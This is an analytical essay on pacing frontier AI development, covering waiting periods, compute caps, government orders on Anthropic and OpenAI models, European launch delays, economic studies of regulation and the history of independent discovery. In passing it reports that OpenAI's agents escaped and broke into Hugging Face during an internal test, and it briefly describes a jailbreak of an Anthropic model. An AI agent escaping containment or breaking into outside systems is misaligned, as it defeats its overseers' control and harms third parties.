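Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits would provide less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. If delay were proportional to the length of the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because long waits cause less delay per day of waiting. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a stricter rule under which developers could use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

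*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) distinguishes waiting periods that restrict only a company's own use of a new model from those that withhold the model from everyone. Under the first kind, the public could get the model before its makers were allowed to do research with it. That would give society more warning, but competitors could use the model for their own research in the meantime.

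### Why a compute cap costs more

Under Larsen and Dean's cap, a company could use at most 15% of its compute for work that makes models more capable, including experiments, training, preparing data and running AI assistants for any of those purposes. In their example of a company without a cap, this work uses 64% of compute and customers get 19%. In a second example, with capability research cut to about 20%, customers get 51%, and the shares for safety research and for detecting misuse nearly triple.

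Cutting capability research's share of compute from 64% to 15% leaves it with less than a quarter of its previous compute. If a company's total compute grows by 180% a year, research compute takes about 17 months to return to its old level. In the compute-only model, the delay in capabilities would eventually reach 17 months too. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is somewhat lower, perhaps because labour makes up for some of the missing compute. This is the only delay in the table that would clearly show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

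Compute caps slow research as soon as they take effect, while waiting periods do little until each new model makes a large difference to researchers' work. Lifland and colleagues think time gained later is worth more, since more capable models could then help with safety research. Even so, Lifland and Dean rate caps as equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would prefer to have both.

A rule that reserves compute for safety slows the frontier only if the compute comes out of capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows this in an economic model built outside the AI Futures Project. If the company takes the compute from customers instead, capabilities arrive on the same dates as they would without the rule. In Gan's baseline, extra safety research using customers' compute cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and the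 best rule that also slowed capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. The 75% is an assumption, which the AI Futures Project also used in August. But if Gan is right about the rest, much of the reduction in risk that people want from a slowdown might be possible without slowing capability research.

All of these rules depend on outsiders being able to see what a company does with its chips. In an earlier essay on disclosure, Lifland argues that even waiting periods depend on this, because an auditor who sees only part of the compute can't tell whether a new model is running on the rest. Under the proposal, companies would log and classify their computing work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that a thorough audit could limit the error to about 6%. If that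 means 6% of a company's total compute, the true share of capability research under a 15% cap could be as high as 21%, which would shorten the delay by about four months.

### The assumptions that matter most

When AI would take off without any pacing is more uncertain than the effect of any measure in the table. In *AI Takeoff*, Bodkin (2026) changed one part of the AI Futures Project's model, and the forecast date moved by 20 months.

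Bodkin divides research taste into two skills. The first is predicting which small experiments will still work at large scale. Developers find out quickly whether such a prediction was right, so they can train AI to make better ones. The second, which Bodkin calls validity, is knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model. That takes feedback from real use, which is slow to arrive and hard to measure. The AI Futures Project assumes that at the 2025 pace of progress, AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations a year, where one standard deviation is the spread among human researchers. Bodkin keeps this rate for the first skill but assumes half a standard deviation a year for validity.

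In Bodkin's model, AI automates nearly all white-collar work in June 2027 if both skills improve at the fast rate, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. If validity improves at the slow rate instead, the date is February 2029. The half standard deviation is also an assumption, but present evidence doesn't rule it out. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, where validity matters least.

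A delay also adds proportionally less time when the date is later. A four-month delay would lengthen the time until June 2027 by more than half, but the time until February 2029 by only about 15%.

Another crucial assumption is how much of the present acceleration comes from AI. METR tentatively estimated about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR had ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but that does not rule out growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the argument is suggestive but not conclusive.

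Tadepalli's analysis, if right, strengthens the case for compute caps over waiting periods. It uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, cutting capability research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute, with labour unchanged, would slow progress in methods by about half. Restricting the use of new models enough to halve effective labour would slow it by about a third.

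Others doubt that AI assistance will ever speed up research enough for a wait to matter. The computer scientist Narayanan points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task, and so remain the bottleneck. If research only doubled in speed from here, a 60-day wait would delay progress by 30 to 42 days in total. A waiting period would therefore cause little delay if the sceptics are right and be most effective if they are wrong, which Lifland and colleagues count in its favour.

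Even people who take a rapid takeoff seriously disagree widely. Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

### Whether a slowdown in America would spread to China

American law could impose a waiting period or a compute cap on American companies but not on Chinese ones. Opponents of pacing fear that Chinese developers would use the time to overtake American ones. *America First*, an essay published on Substack, argues that this fear is hard to reconcile with another common claim, that Chinese models owe their progress to copying American ones. If that claim is true, the essay suggests, slowing American models might slow progress worldwide without any treaty. The essay describes this as speculation and calls for the missing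 measurement of how much of each foreign model's ability derives from American models.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the American frontier and would need a year to catch up if the frontier halted. This implies that China, on its own, would advance at roughly a third to two-thirds of the frontier's present pace, so American companies could slow to somewhere in that range without losing their lead. The waiting periods that Amodei proposes would probably keep them well above that range, at least at first. A 15% cap would be a closer call, because a one-year delay to something otherwise due in about a year would halve the pace, putting it within the range. These comparisons depend on the one-year catch-up time, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

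*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American advantage in compute matters more than the lead in months and will last longer. Parrack puts that advantage at nine to one, somewhat above Epoch AI's estimate. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a comparable Chinese one, and Parrack estimates that this lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. An American company could therefore use part of its lead to work on safety and still progress faster than its rival later. With equally good models, the United States could also run about nine times as many copies as China.

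Parrack's figure amounts to assuming that research speed rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, a 15% cap would erase the whole advantage. An American company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute would have about 0.8 times the research compute of an uncapped Chinese rival that still used 64%, and would do research about 10% more slowly. A 20% cap would leave the two about level.

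Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. China might pool its companies' compute while American companies kept competing with each other. Four Chinese companies of the size Parrack describes would together have slightly more compute than one leading American company. Export controls might also fail, or American companies might misjudge their lead and lose it.

Parrack also questions whether pacing would delay the United States much. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, pauses after its agents escaped, and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. Avoiding a few weeks of disruption would roughly offset a 14-day waiting period, but only a small part of the year's delay that a 15% cap might cause.

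Theft could matter more than any of these calculations. If Chinese agents can steal an American model soon after it exists, racing ahead gains the United States very little. Parrack argues, as do Lifland and colleagues, that American companies should use a slowdown to protect their models, which could leave them with a larger lead. Once Chinese developers can no longer steal or distil American models, they will advance more slowly, but a later American slowdown will also do less to hold them back because they will depend less on American progress.

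## Laws, bans and government orders

Waiting periods and compute caps would regulate what companies do with a model before anyone outside the company has seen it. Most of the rules that governments have adopted apply later, restricting the release or use of a finished model. Only a few impose duties on companies while they are developing a model, and nobody has yet measured how those duties affect the pace of development. Chip controls and data-centre moratoria act even earlier, by limiting the supply of compute.

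### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. The authority lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the ban was sudden and applied to only one country, economists could compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries.

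Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban within three weeks. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Their main measure was whether a user published a release, a version of a program that others can download and install. In the first two working days of the ban, users in Italy became about 50% less likely to publish one, relative to the other users. After that, the difference was small and no longer statistically significant.

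The 50% drop was a fragile result. On a typical day only 2.4% of the users published a release, so the drop amounted to 1.2 percentage points. It appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and even their output did not change significantly on broader measures.

A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which dropped the main result. The new paper used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and counted several kinds of contribution together. It found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italian users closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests on a project's to-do list). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to contribute something in the two working days after the ban.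 They may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, or it may have distracted them.

Programmers could also get around the ban. Google searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped in Italy, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Even a ban with no workarounds would have provided little evidence about frontier AI development, because OpenAI's researchers in California could use ChatGPT throughout.

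### Eighteen days without Fable 5

An American order in June 2026 is more informative, because it applied to a frontier developer's staff. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's employees. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign customers from American ones, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

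As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. This one consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile retrained the filter that screens requests. Techopedia reports that the new filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time in government tests. Anthropic admits that the filter also flags more harmless requests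 during routine coding.

The order probably slowed Anthropic's internal development a little. Kim reports in *Why the US gov forced Anthropic's top models offline* that the company's non-American researchers lost access to its top models. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that they included Andrej Karpathy, one of the field's best-known researchers. But the order did not bar American staff, and non-American staff could still use Claude Opus 4.8.

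Anthropic has not published an estimate of the lost work. Suppose half of its researchers lost access to the new models for 18 days. If those models made research 20% faster than Opus 4.8 did, they lost three days of progress, which averages to about a day and a half across the company. If the new models doubled the speed of research, the company lost four and a half days. Some staff also had to negotiate with officials and build the new filter. A loss of a few days would not have shown up in METR's October assessment.

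A second order of this kind might do less damage because companies could prepare for it, whereas Anthropic had only a few hours. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's home country. Defence contractors and chipmakers have for decades written plans that set out who may see what, so that most of their staff can keep working. But under a much longer order, foreign staff would fall further behind with each new model they couldn't use.

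### GPT-5.6 and review before release

The administration had said it wanted a lighter system. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework in which developers show the government their most capable models before release. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the government gets up to 30 days with a model, cut from 90 in an earlier draft. This period comes before the company shares the model with trusted partners, and public release usually comes later still, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

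Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners, and Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly phoned Altman to warn against a public release without approval.

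OpenAI gave the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June. The government cleared a general release 12 days later, and OpenAI set it for 9 July, as 9to5Mac reported. Unusually, there is good evidence of what would have happened without the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Altman said OpenAI had been planning an open launch on 26 June. The request therefore delayed the general release by 13 days.

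There is no sign that the request delayed development. OpenAI's researchers already had GPT-5.6, and the request concerned only outside customers. OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the long-term default. Even if the ECI used GPT-5.6's general release date, 13 days would amount to only about half a point.

A 30-day review needn't delay a release by 30 days, since it can run alongside the company's own tests. GPT-4's seven months of testing would have left plenty of time for a review, but the shorter testing periods of 2026 made a delay more likely. It is unclear how often reviews have delayed releases. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

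Long reviews could slow followers more than leaders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a company deciding how to release a powerful AI system it already has. In the model, withholding the system delays only people who cannot get the same capability another way, such as by stealing it, distilling it or using a rival's version. Commey's baseline assumes that well-resourced attackers would find a substitute in about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders in about 1.43 years. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper is about security rather than the pace of development. But a review also keeps a new system from competitors that rely on distillation, so it could lengthen the American lead over China without moving the frontier.

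### Late launches in Europe

Europeans have often had to wait much longer than 13 days.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Delay | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI assistant | April 2024, in its wide release | March 2025 | 11 months | The Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts |
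| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies and residents | Not released to them | "Unpredictable" regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition rules on opening Apple's systems to rivals |

Most of these delays came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. The AI Act did not require any of them, because its rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025.

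Companies have an interest in blaming regulation, and some delays might have happened anyway. Apple's features, for example, initially worked only in American English. But Europeans could use them in American English from October 2024 on Macs, which the Digital Markets Act doesn't cover, and had to wait until March 2025 to use them on iPhones. That makes Apple's explanation fairly convincing, although the company chose to withhold the features rather than find a way to comply sooner.

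Meta's case comes closest to a delay in development. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked the company to hold off training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta did not start until late May 2025. Yet it released Llama 3.1, its largest model up to then, only five weeks after the request. Losing one source of data evidently did not stop Meta from training models, though that data might have made some of them better at European languages.

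### Rules that reach the developer

Four sets of rules come closer to the work of frontier developers.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers in the EU market of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
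| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and models above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents and risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation, more for later ones |
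| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Services open to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and register | Loss of permission to operate |

None of them requires permission to start a training run. The AI Act comes closest to regulating training itself, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate models, fine their developers and take models off the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission expects developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, so it is unclear how far the law applies to a company's research.

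SB 53 might affect training less directly. It requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a promise to stop at some level of danger is now legally binding. The closest recorded case to a training delay caused by a law is OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, which it made under a rule in its own framework. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI adopted the framework before the law existed and did not cite SB 53 among its reasons. A $1 million fine is also small for OpenAI, which spends about that much on compute every ten minutes.

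No developer has publicly attributed a delayed or cancelled training run to the AI Act or the state laws, and there is no good measurement of the staff time these laws require. Compliance would have to take a lot of staff time to slow development much. By the same rough calculation as for Anthropic's staff transfers, a company that moved 20 of its 1,000 model-builders to compliance work would lose about two days of progress a year. Lawyers and policy staff, who don't build models, do much of this work.

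An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It would have required developers of very large models to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down fully before they began training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but not to delay them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

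China is stricter about release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says the Chinese government can veto which AI products citizens use and what those products say. The rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 and announced an improved version of the underlying model in June, but opened the chatbot to everyone only on 31 August, when regulators granted the first approvals. The approval system delayed the chatbot's public release but did not stop Baidu from improving the model.

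### What economists have found in other industries

Frontier AI has so few developers that economists have learned much more about regulation and innovation from industries with thousands of firms. They have found that rules can have large effects, but that these effects depend heavily on which firms a rule applies to.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The study relies largely on comparing the store before and after the law, because app makers worldwide serve European users, which left no good control group.

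The GDPR also reduced how much compute firms used. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud company to compare its European customers with similar American ones. The European customers cut their data storage by 26% and their computing by 15%. The study has a proper comparison group, and the computing it measures is close to an input that matters for AI.

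Neither result transfers easily to frontier developers. A small app earns so little that modest legal costs can make it not worth keeping, whereas a frontier developer spends billions of dollars on a product it expects to sell worldwide. The typical cloud customer was an ordinary business that used data to run its operations and could save money by keeping less of it. An AI company that kept less data would have a worse model to sell.

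In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French firms, which face additional labour rules once they have 50 employees. Firms just below that size were noticeably less likely to innovate, apparently because success would have made them grow past the threshold. From this the economists estimated that the rules act like a 2.5% tax on profits and lower economy-wide innovation by about 5.4%.

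The French rules discouraged small improvements much more than radical inventions. A firm is unlikely to give up a breakthrough to avoid extra paperwork, and the same is presumably true of companies that hope to build superintelligence. The leading AI developers are also far above the revenue and compute thresholds in AI laws, so they can't escape the rules by staying slightly smaller. Even if the 5.4% applied to the frontier, it would lower the ECI by less than one point a year.

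### Do rules slow progress or redirect it?

Critics of regulation can cite most of this evidence. AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues that European rules have delayed products and discouraged investment, and that government licensing would protect established companies from new competitors. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, warned in June that the new American limits on releases could slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals. The late launches and the studies of the GDPR support the claims about products and small firms, but they don't show slower progress at the frontier.

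Europe's lack of a frontier developer is weak evidence that its strict rules slow AI development, because Europe also has far less money for AI and the United States was ahead long before the AI Act. DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, did much of its best-known work in London while the GDPR applied there in full. It had a rich American owner, which suggests that money mattered more than privacy law.

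Uncertainty about the rules may do more harm than the rules themselves. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes American policy in June as a series of interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules. A company that can't predict whether the government will withdraw its next model may have less reason to invest in it, though OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their spending on compute in 2026.

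*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty and steering innovation in a useful direction. It draws on Porter and van der Linde's argument that environmental rules can lead firms to inventions that partly or fully offset the cost of complying. A later review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that such rules have generally had small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. Abiri goes further and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but this overstates the standards' role, since both companies also received a lot of government support.

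The order against Fable 5 is a small example of redirection in AI. It led Anthropic to build a better filter in less than three weeks, work that it might otherwise have done later or not at all. Anthropic hasn't disclosed who built the filter, so it is unclear whether the work took time away from capability research.

Others think the present rules are too light to show either effect. In another article, Just Security notes that the June executive order is voluntary and argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to turn it into a permit system without a new law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) disagrees and calls the result a de facto licensing system, as does the Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics. These two critics are probably right about the pressure on companies, because OpenAI had good reason to treat a request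 as an order after what happened to Anthropic. But the government was still licensing releases, not training runs.

The last view therefore fits the evidence on the frontier best. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of a model's public release and too little to how companies run and contain it. A review before release would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during an internal test.

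## Whether someone else would soon have made the same advance

Delaying one company does little to slow the frontier if another is about to make the same advance. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Ogburn concluded that the knowledge and tools a society already has largely determine what people invent next. Once boats and steam engines existed, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat.

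The sociologist Robert Merton went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. His examples include Henry Cavendish, who left much of his work unpublished. Other scientists made the same discoveries without knowing about his, though sometimes decades later. Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

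Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about timing. Historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed. If too few people work on it, Merton warned, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Merton also thought that geniuses make a difference. Others would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but it would take a considerable number of people to do so.

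### What the lists leave out

A list of simultaneous inventions can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. Ogburn replied that once people know about an invention they have no reason to invent it again, so a single invention does not show that nobody else could have made it. That is true, but it means we can't learn much from a list of either single or simultaneous inventions. Ogburn and Thomas also allowed long gaps, counting Mendel's 1865 work on heredity together with its rediscovery in 1900.

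Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count all the discoveries in a field. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein structure they solve in a shared database before publication, and about 2.9% of those proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents.

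If a scientist drops an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3% a year, the idea will more likely than not still be unpublished after 20 years. Clancy points out that this treats all ideas alike, and concludes that independent discovery is much more common for ideas that people already expect to be important, which certainly include better AI. But a 50% chance that a rival makes the same advance within a year would be about twenty times the figure for an ordinary paper.

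Wars provide a cleaner test, because they stop scientists from learning what the other side has found. Researchers who are cut off from one another often go in different directions. In the First World War, citations of enemy scientists' work fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' papers grew less similar in topic each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, and then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

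Another approach is to ask how long each invention had been possible before someone made it. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to do this for a wide range of inventions, and that most came fairly soon after they became possible. Stethoscopes, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have. The inventions counted as coming fairly soon include the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903, which Potter's analysis suggests was feasible by the late 1880s. That delay of about 15 years is short in the history of technology, but it is longer than the history of deep learning since 2012.

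### The Mechanize argument

Barnett and colleagues apply this tradition to AI. They argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, in a sequence that nobody chose, and that inventors exploit a new possibility soon after it appears. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany, for example, first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Isolated societies also find similar solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. The paper also argues that machines able to replace workers entirely will be more competitive than machines that only assist them, so anyone who refuses to build the more competitive machines will fall behind.

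Comparing civilisations gives only weak evidence about when an invention will appear. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 2,000 years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. Drago adds that some societies had a technology within reach and didn't use it. Mesoamericans made wheeled toys but not carts, although the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people can push carts too. Barnett and colleagues count the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently, whereas Ogburn thought it had probably been invented only once.

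The evidence from simultaneous discovery is better, but it counts against relying on one company's restraint, not against measures that affect every developer. When strangers make the same invention in the same year, the likely reason is that their shared tools and knowledge mattered more than who they were. Chip supplies, research budgets and laws are also conditions that competitors share. If two companies are about to reach the same result because both have just received new chips, stopping one changes little, but delaying the chips would have delayed both.

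Other critics accept part of the argument. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, who is also a technological determinist, compares AI to the end of the British Empire. The United States, Canada and India were all going to become independent eventually, but they did so in very different ways, with lasting consequences. Keller argues that moving faster towards automation leaves society less time to prepare. Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues overlook the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Such an improvement could matter a great deal for an international agreement, but the historical record can't test whether it will happen.

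The essay's one AI example is the two-year gap between the arrival of enough compute for GPT-4, around 2020, and the model's training. Without OpenAI, the gap might have been more than three years, since Google announced the first clear rival, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023. That estimate assumes Google would have worked just as fast with no GPT-4 to compete against. Developers also need more than compute. The Roots of Progress warns that anyone who says an invention could have come much earlier must check every part, material and manufacturing process, since a minor detail can delay the whole invention.

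### How long rivals took to catch up

Rivals have matched most major advances in AI within about a year. The dates in the table are when companies published or announced their results.

| Advance | First | First comparable rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large language model | OpenAI's GPT-3, May 2020 | AI21's Jurassic-1, August 2021 | 14 months |
| Realistic images from text | OpenAI's DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Google's Imagen, May 2022 | 7 weeks |
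| GPT-4-level model | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 9 months |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI, 19 July 2025 | Google DeepMind, 21 July 2025 | 2 days |

Some of these choices are debatable. In spring 2021, Huawei and the Korean company Naver announced models about as large as GPT-3, but built them mainly for Chinese and Korean. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so Google may have been more than nine months behind in development.

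A short gap shows that advances spread quickly, but the rival might have taken longer to make the advance on its own. It may have read about the method, hired people who knew it or trained its model on the leader's outputs. Anthropic also matched GPT-4, in March 2024, but former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so its success is weak evidence of what people with no connection to OpenAI would have done. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, rivals can see from its results that something works and stop spending time on other ideas.

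The two shortest gaps are the best evidence of independent work. Google could hardly have copied DALL·E 2 in seven weeks, and Imagen processed text differently, though both systems relied on published research into diffusion, a method that creates an image by gradually removing noise. At the Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their models on the same exam, which explains why the results came out almost together. Neither had time to copy the other, but by then both had been working on reasoning models for at least several months.

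Google's earlier models give some idea of how soon a model of GPT-4's scale would have appeared without OpenAI. Google published its PaLM language model in April 2022, and GPT-4 used roughly eight times as much training compute. The compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, Google would have reached GPT-4's scale around August 2023, a year after OpenAI finished training it. OpenAI's own models contributed to that growth, so Google might have taken longer without the competition.

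Reasoning models are harder to judge. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made it difficult for rivals to train on, but DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek had already described the reinforcement learning method it later used to train R1 in February 2024. In August 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley showed that letting a model compute for longer on each answer could sometimes help more than making the model larger. Several groups were thus close to the idea before o1 came out. But the press had been reporting on OpenAI's secret reasoning project since November 2023, and DeepSeek credits o1 in its R1 paper as the first model to improve results through longer reasoning. Without OpenAI, reasoning models would probably have arrived between a few months and a year later.

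### Chance in the rise of deep learning

Earlier events may have depended more on luck, because far fewer people were working on neural networks. The delays below are rough judgements of how long the field would have taken to find another way.

| What might have been missing | Next-best route | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips made for games | Large clusters of ordinary processors, or purpose-built chips | 2 to 5 years |
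| The ImageNet dataset | Speech recognition, or companies' own photo collections | 1 to 2 years |
| The few groups that kept working on neural networks | Newcomers who revived the old papers on faster computers | 3 to 10 years |
| The transformer | Other designs that process text in parallel | 1 to 3 years |
| OpenAI's early bet on scale | Gradual growth at Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | 1 to 2 years |

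Without graphics chips, researchers would have waited six to nine years for ordinary processors to become as cheap for the same work. But a rich company could have made the same advance sooner. In 2012 Google trained a large neural network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and by 2015 it was using an AI chip it had designed. However, Google made that chip because deep learning was already working, and the small university groups that had shown this could not have afforded thousands of processors.

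Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs labelled with the help of paid online workers, in 2009. AlexNet, a neural network trained on these images, won a well-known contest in 2012. But other evidence that neural networks worked well was already accumulating. A Swiss group had used them on graphics chips to win a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011, and researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had found that they improved speech recognition. Without ImageNet, one of these results would probably have convinced the field a little later.

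The strongest candidate for an advance that depended on particular people is the work of the few who stayed with neural networks through the 1990s and 2000s. Several people independently discovered their main training method, backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each developed versions in 1985, a year before the paper that made it popular. The method still took more than ten years to catch on, which fits Merton's observation that a published discovery can go unnoticed until someone makes it again.

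By the early 2000s, only a few groups, including those in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Switzerland, were still working seriously on deep networks. If these groups had given up, later researchers could still have read the old papers and tried the methods on much faster computers. But those researchers would have had to rediscover many practical tricks, and their colleagues would have advised them not to try. Merton described this situation, in which too few people are working on a problem for anyone to count on a solution.

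Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in June 2017. Its attention mechanism, which lets a network weight other words by their relevance to the one it is processing, dated from 2014. Facebook researchers had published another fast alternative to the LSTM a month before the transformer. If nobody had found anything better than the LSTM, developers would have needed more compute for the same results. With compute growing fivefold a year, making up for the lost savings would have taken 1.3 to 2.1 years based on what Gundlach and colleagues measured in small experiments, or 3.6 years based on the larger saving they extrapolate to 2023 budgets. Somebody would probably have found another replacement before then, although developers might also have invested less in networks that gained less from scale.

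If Google had kept the transformer secret, other companies would probably have progressed more slowly, but perhaps not for long. All eight researchers who developed it later left Google, and several founded AI companies.

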